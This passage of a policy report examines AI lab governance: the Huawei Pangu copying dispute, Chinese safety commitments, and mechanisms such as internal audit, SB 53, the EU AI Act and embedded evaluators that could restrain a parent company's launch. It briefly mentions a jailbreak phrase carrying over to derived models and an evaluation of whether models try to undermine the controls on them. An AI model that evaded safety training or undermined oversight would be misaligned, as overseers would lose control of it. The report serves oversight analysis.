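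The analysts are hard to question. The paper carries six names, but Zhang (2025) reports that its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. Someone later deleted the paper from GitHub, the code-sharing site, though The Decoder found an archived copy. The anonymity matters less because Huawei had published the model weights, so other people could check the calculations. Later research on tracing models' ancestry, including *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Who Built This Model?* (2026), cites the analysis, though that doesn't by itself confirm the findings.

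### Huawei's denial

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said it had made key innovations in the design, and that this was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips.

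Critics had also found a notice in Huawei's published code that assigned copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports Huawei's explanation that the team had used other open-source code according to the relevant standards. That is plausible, because engineers often reuse the code that runs a model, and the licence usually requires them to keep the notice. The correlations concern the trained weights, and reusing code doesn't mean the team copied those.

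Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that let other companies modify it and sell the result, so if Huawei did build on it, Huawei's main offence was probably denying it.

### The letter

The next day someone claiming to work on Pangu at Noah's Ark posted a long letter in Chinese, *盘古之殇* (roughly "The Tragedy of Pangu"). The writer accused a sibling team, the "small model lab", of passing off other companies' models as its own three times:

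- An earlier Pangu model with 135 billion parameters was really Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B with extra layers. It had 82 layers, whereas the Pangu model it supposedly came from had 107, and parts of its code still carried the name Qwen.
- Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen-2.5 14B, as HonestAGI had said.
- A later model with 718 billion parameters came from DeepSeek's V3, while another Huawei team was struggling to train one of the same size from scratch.

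By this account, the writer's team had fallen well behind Alibaba and other Chinese developers and was under heavy pressure from above. The small model lab then produced its first suspicious success. Test scores rose by about ten points after relatively little training, and executives assumed that the lab had found a better algorithm. The lab also took the other team's data and code and took credit for them.

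The letter even describes a competition between two teams that had each built a tokenizer, the component that splits text into units for the model. Managers compared the tokenizers, found no clear winner and chose the small model lab's version.

More seriously for safety, the writer alleges that Huawei applied its rules unequally. Huawei required teams to record each model's versions and ancestry, which the writer said slowed research, but this requirement never seemed to apply to the small model lab. Some colleagues wanted to report the first relabelled model as business fraud, and the writer heard that managers stopped them. More senior people allegedly found out and did nothing because good results helped them too. That would be deliberate concealment, unlike the structural secrecy Vaughan described at NASA, where nobody needed to hide anything.

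Nobody has verified the letter. The writer provides no internal records, for fear of being identified, admits that some of the account comes from colleagues, and is obviously resentful about credit. The writer also says that disguising Pangu Pro MoE took more computing power than training a similar model from scratch would have, which is odd if the aim was to take a shortcut. But the writer admits that HonestAGI's analysis may not be strong enough, describes their own team's failures at length, and regrets signing some of the technical reports.

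The letter isn't fully independent support for HonestAGI either, since the writer had already read the analysis. Its claims about the other two models were new, but outsiders can't easily check a model that Huawei used internally and supplied to customers. Huawei's statement came out before the letter, so it doesn't address those claims.

The director of Noah's Ark left Huawei in 2026 after nearly nine years. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* says he founded an AI agent start-up, but doesn't attribute his departure to the dispute.

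### Why a model's ancestry matters for safety

This concerns research honesty rather than a dangerous release, but safety reporting depends on honesty because almost everything outsiders know about a model's tests comes from the people who built it. A team willing to invent a model's history might also invent its test results. A false history could also hide a model's weaknesses from its users. Suppose researchers discover a phrase that makes Qwen-2.5 ignore its safety training. If Pangu descends from Qwen, the phrase may well work on Pangu too, but a hospital that believes Huawei trained Pangu from scratch has no reason to check.

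If the letter is accurate, Huawei is the closest match among these companies for the claim that internal competition makes labs cut corners. The match is imperfect because the precaution that lapsed was record-keeping rather than safety testing and, according to the letter, much of the pressure came from Alibaba and DeepSeek. The case also counts against the idea that a common owner restrains its labs, since Huawei allegedly enforced its rules on one team and exempted the other.

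### What the groups promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialised team, and have experts attack models before each release or update. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks, and do safety research.

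Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares this document with the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier. Much of the language is similar, but the Chinese version has more on data security, adds a clause on open-source models, and omits the dangerous capability levels central to the Seoul text. It may have more influence in China than a purely private promise, because the alliance works under the guidance of China's industry ministry. Zhipu, a start-up, was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments at first. MLex (2025) reports that two other Chinese start-ups, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined the following February.

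The signatories are legal entities, so it isn't always clear which labs the promise covers.

| Group | Who signed | Does it cover the competing teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies | Probably, since both Pangu teams were in the same company |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems | Probably, as this is a main operating company |
| Alibaba and Ant | Alibaba (China) and Ant, separately | Each signed for itself, and Alibaba's signature doesn't mention its cloud division |
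| ByteDance | Beijing Volcano Engine, its cloud company | Unclear for Seed and Flow |

The text refers to safety work "within the enterprise" without defining the enterprise, and it doesn't mention subsidiaries. It sets no penalty and gives nobody the power to stop a release. It also doesn't require a company to state what a model was built from, so Huawei wouldn't clearly have broken its terms even if everything in the letter were true.

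"Safety" also has a broader meaning in China. Ten of the seventeen signatories contributed to standards that took effect in November 2025, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Sample questions, published as a supplement, check whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. A Chinese lab could therefore do well on a safety test that does little to assess risks from weapons or loss of control.

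Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks and promotes AI safety, reports in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* that the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued final measures in April 2026 requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects. A company presumably can't abolish such a committee as easily as Google closed its advisory council, though it may still choose the members. A committee for each lab would work quite differently from one for the whole group.

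ByteDance has gone furthest in changing its structure. In August 2026 it reportedly created a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed and Flow, led by a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department*, 2026). This formally puts safety staff outside the reporting line of the people training the models. But the department grew out of a team that supplied Seed with data. Its reported tasks so far are mostly finding, cleaning and checking data, and nobody has reported that it can block a launch.

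### The missing release records

Outsiders can't compare what labs in the Chinese groups built with what each withheld, as they can for Google's two labs. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 percent) of the 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, released between 2021 and September 2026. Only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately, and the percentage may exaggerate the problem somewhat because developers often release one model in many sizes. Alibaba has published a report on its alignment work, attack testing and content filters, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* summarises.

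The cases of restraint that stand out in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter in autumn 2026 come from start-ups. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. Neither is known for running rival labs, so these decisions don't support the idea that sibling labs restrain each other. They don't refute it either, because the large groups may have held back models without telling anyone.

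Even the Pangu letter doesn't link the rivalry to a release date. The writer was surprised that the small-model lab dared to publish its model's weights at all, but doesn't say who approved the release or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous uses first.

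## What kind of arrangement can hold when the parent company disagrees?

An arrangement is most likely to hold when someone the parent company can't dismiss or overrule has the right to enforce it. Few existing arrangements meet that condition. In the table, "repeal" means ending a rule lawfully, without breaking it.

| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | What a breach costs the parent | Who can repeal it |
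|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or ownership rights | Whoever holds the rights, if the parent doesn't control them | Damages, or a court order | The parties, together |
| Reporting lines | Senior managers or the board | Usually nothing outside the company | The parent |
| Public promise by the whole company | Nobody directly | Embarrassment, and perhaps some staff | The company |
| Law | A regulator or attorney general | Fines | Legislators |
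| Outside assessors with inside access | Nobody, though assessors can publish | Bad publicity | The company, by ending their access |

### Contracts and ownership

A research division such as Google Brain has no legal existence apart from its company, so it can't sign a contract with its owner, and any promise the parent makes to it is only a management policy. A subsidiary such as DeepMind is a separate company and can sign contracts. But its directors normally decide whether to sue, and a parent that owns all the shares can replace them. The parent can also get both companies to agree to cancel the contract. DeepMind's managers could therefore have been right about what Google owed them and still had no way to sue.

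A promise binds the parent company only if someone else can enforce it. The founders could keep personal rights under the sale contract, or a trust could own a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. Outsiders could also hold board seats that the parent can't take away, as in Project Mario's proposed board of nine.

Even then, a court may not be much help. A trust that loses its say over a release hasn't lost money, so a judge may find little to compensate. An order stopping the launch would be more useful, but the trust would have to learn of the plan and get to court in time.

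Some AI companies have given outsiders power over their boards. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) mentions that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and that a nonprofit governed OpenAI's business. But most of the nonprofit's directors left after firing Altman in 2023 and then taking him back. Staff can also press a parent company by protesting, forming a union or threatening to quit. They don't always do so in favour of caution, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft after he was fired.

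### Reporting lines

A parent company can put safety staff inside the lab, in a central office or in a team that answers to the board. Banks often combine these in a scheme called the "three lines of defence", which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies to AI companies. The first line is the managers who build a product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists, such as risk managers and lawyers, who help and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, a team that checks the work of both and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee.

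Internal audit gives a lab with safety concerns a way to reach the board without going through the chief executive. Outside directors work part-time and rely heavily on what executives tell them, so they need someone to assess how reliable that information is. Large technology companies generally have internal auditors already, but according to Schuett these teams often neglect AI's risks to society.

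*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and the way the company makes decisions. Tests of models cost the most and go out of date fastest, while audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid for longer. An audit of decision-making also seems the most useful for a lab that expects a dispute, because it could establish months before a launch whether anyone has the power to refuse it. But Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone currently checks whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks.

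It isn't clear how well the three lines work even in banking. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the scheme reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of audited units thought risk had fallen more than managers of other units did, but their perception is fairly weak evidence. Critics add that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show it, which was also the problem with NASA's safety regulators.

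Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can also capture internal auditors informally, and that auditors may delay launches. He argues that delay can be in a company's interest, since Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That argument might persuade a board worried about its share price, but it won't help the lab if the board wants the launch as much as the chief executive does.

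### What ethics staff reported

Two field studies looked at how staff responsible for ethics get on inside technology companies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a sizeable presence in California. All but two led teams or had ethics in their job description. The interviewees struggled to say where ethics belonged in the hierarchy, because legal, policy, safety, research and product design all had some claim to it. They were also unsure whether to report to an inward-facing executive, such as the chief technical officer, or an outward-facing one, such as the chief lawyer.

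Metcalf and colleagues concluded that the industry's faith in markets and technical fixes might absorb its commitment to ethics. One interviewee said that ethics never makes a company money but "can save you a lot of money". Another said that as companies mature, responsibility moves up to directors and lawyers, who in some countries are personally liable. If so, the law may help ethics staff more than a better position in the company hierarchy would.

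For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. The ethics staff usually had friendly colleagues but generally had no authority to require changes before a launch. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for advice only after training a model. A director at one large company said small teams couldn't keep auditing every product.

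Reorganisations further weakened ethics staff who had no formal power, because they relied on personal relationships that they lost whenever the company moved people around. One intern had three bosses in three months. Another person left his company because he had no protection and expected to become the whistleblower if something went wrong near a launch.

Both samples are small, and neither study names the companies, so readers can't check whether any had rival labs. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. The people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk. One of the paper's authors also worked at Google Research. Still, the findings fit what happened at Google, where reviewers couldn't stop Bard and testers feared that the 2026 team transfer would cut them off from Gemini's developers.

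The interviews also suggest that no single position in the company is ideal. Ethics staff said their advice worked best early in a project, which favours putting them in the lab, but their managers there want to launch. One compromise is to keep testers close to the model and have someone outside the lab protect their jobs. Similarly, European Union law bars banks from removing their head of risk without the approval of the board in its supervisory role. A parent company could adopt such a rule voluntarily, but it could also drop it later.

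### Promises by the whole company

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that insiders and outsiders would test their models before release. In Seoul the following May, sixteen companies agreed to set limits on severe risks, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep within those limits.

Like Google's AI Principles, these promises cover the whole company, so they apply whichever lab builds the model. Breaking a promise to a government is also more embarrassing than breaking one to a subsidiary. But the companies set the limits themselves, neither document includes a penalty for breaking them, and a lab has no more right than anyone else to make its parent keep the promises.

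A company that has made two promises can also keep only the weaker one. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI announced a pilot that appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and didn't mention Altman's pledge. In that accord, companies had promised only to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz still welcomed the pilot, because nobody had forced OpenAI to act, and hoped it would lead to fuller access.

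### Laws in California and Europe

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, gives some of these voluntary rules legal force. It requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and implement a safety framework (CalMatters). A developer that doesn't follow its own framework may have to pay a civil penalty, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

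The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which would have paid for less than five hours of DeepMind's operations in the early 2020s. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Earlier proposals would have required outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe, but the final law doesn't.

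A company can't easily escape SB 53 by training its models in a small subsidiary, because the law counts the revenue of affiliates, including the parent, toward its threshold of $500 million a year. But if two sibling labs were separate companies, each might publish its own framework, and the parent could train a risky model under the looser one.

Moving decisions between offices is easier still. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't name the approving body, so Google could presumably give that power to a different office without breaking its own rules. The law requires a developer to follow its framework only until the developer changes it, which it can do if it publishes any important change within 30 days and gives a reason.

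The European Union's AI Act has larger penalties, with fines for companies that provide general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that has someone else develop a model and then markets it under its own name can count as a provider, so a parent can't avoid the duties by leaving the training to a subsidiary. The accompanying code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

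Companies that sign the code must decide who will check whether they manage the most serious risks adequately, and the results must reach the board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that signatories can choose how to organise these checks. The code makes it harder for executives to keep the board uninformed, but it does not let a lab veto its parent company's decisions.

The law more directly helps staff who want to report their employer. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 bans rules that stop certain employees from disclosing information when they have reasonable cause to believe the developer is endangering the public or breaking the law. The protection covers employees who work on the most serious safety risks, so a lab's testers would probably qualify. The man who left his company because he lacked protection might have been safer under this law.

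### Outside assessors with inside access

Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to its internal tools in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to criminals. METR would see the evidence and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

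In November METR published the first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

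A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. Replying for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said the company couldn't give the committee the full report because the information could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason is serious, since publishing its methods could intensify the race, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

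*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) examines whether METR's reviews constrain the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has still criticised Anthropic in public. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, so Anthropic didn't have to change a decision.

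Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes, is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce. The last two have published some of their terms. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team has access only within an agreed scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

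Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, all four assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly what limits it worked under, which helps keep readers from mistaking a narrow review for a general finding of safety. But in a short pilot, an assessor who hopes for a second contract has a reason to go easy on the company, and one who leaves after six weeks may miss an important release.

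### A launch the lab considers unready

Suppose a wholly owned lab has built a model that may be capable of serious cyberattacks. The lab wants six more weeks to finish its safety case. A competitor has just released a similar model, so the parent wants to launch on Friday.

If a parent company makes its safety promises only to the lab, putting them in a contract doesn't help, because the parent can tell the lab's directors not to sue. A trust with a right of veto could ask a court to stop a launch, but someone would have to tell the trust about the dispute beforehand.

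Inside the company, the lab's head of safety can raise an objection with the lab's chief, but the chief reports to the executive who wants the launch. Internal audit could take the matter to the board's audit committee. Directors may agree to an emergency call, but they would hear a technical argument for perhaps an hour and then have to choose between the lab and the chief executive they appointed.

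Public promises probably won't delay the launch either. The parent can decide that the risk is within the limits it set for itself, or call the release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53's effect depends on the wording of the company's framework. If the framework forbids release until the lab's own head of safety accepts the safety case, launching on Friday breaks the law. If it requires only the company's approval, an executive can approve the unfinished case, and the launch may violate neither the framework nor the law.

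Even a clear breach might be profitable. If the model would earn $10 million a week, a six-week wait would cost the parent $60 million, and a single $1 million penalty wouldn't deter it even if the penalty were certain. A European fine might, because the maximum for a company with annual sales of $400 billion is $12 billion, and a 0.5 percent chance of paying that would offset the gain from launching early. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and they would investigate after the launch.

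Embedded assessors might learn of the disagreement by Friday if their agreement covers release decisions. They couldn't stop the launch, and the company could redact details from their report or ask them to delay it. The report would still worry the parent company because it could give a regulator evidence of a breach.

The lab's best chance is to combine several of these safeguards before any dispute starts. The framework could name the person in the lab who must approve a safety case, and require the board to record its reasons whenever it overrules that person. The assessors could have the right to disclose an override within two days, without the technical details. A parent that wanted to launch over the lab's objection would then have to overrule the lab on the record, or rewrite the framework and justify the change publicly. It could still go ahead, but outsiders would know while the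 company could still withdraw the model, unless it had released the weights.
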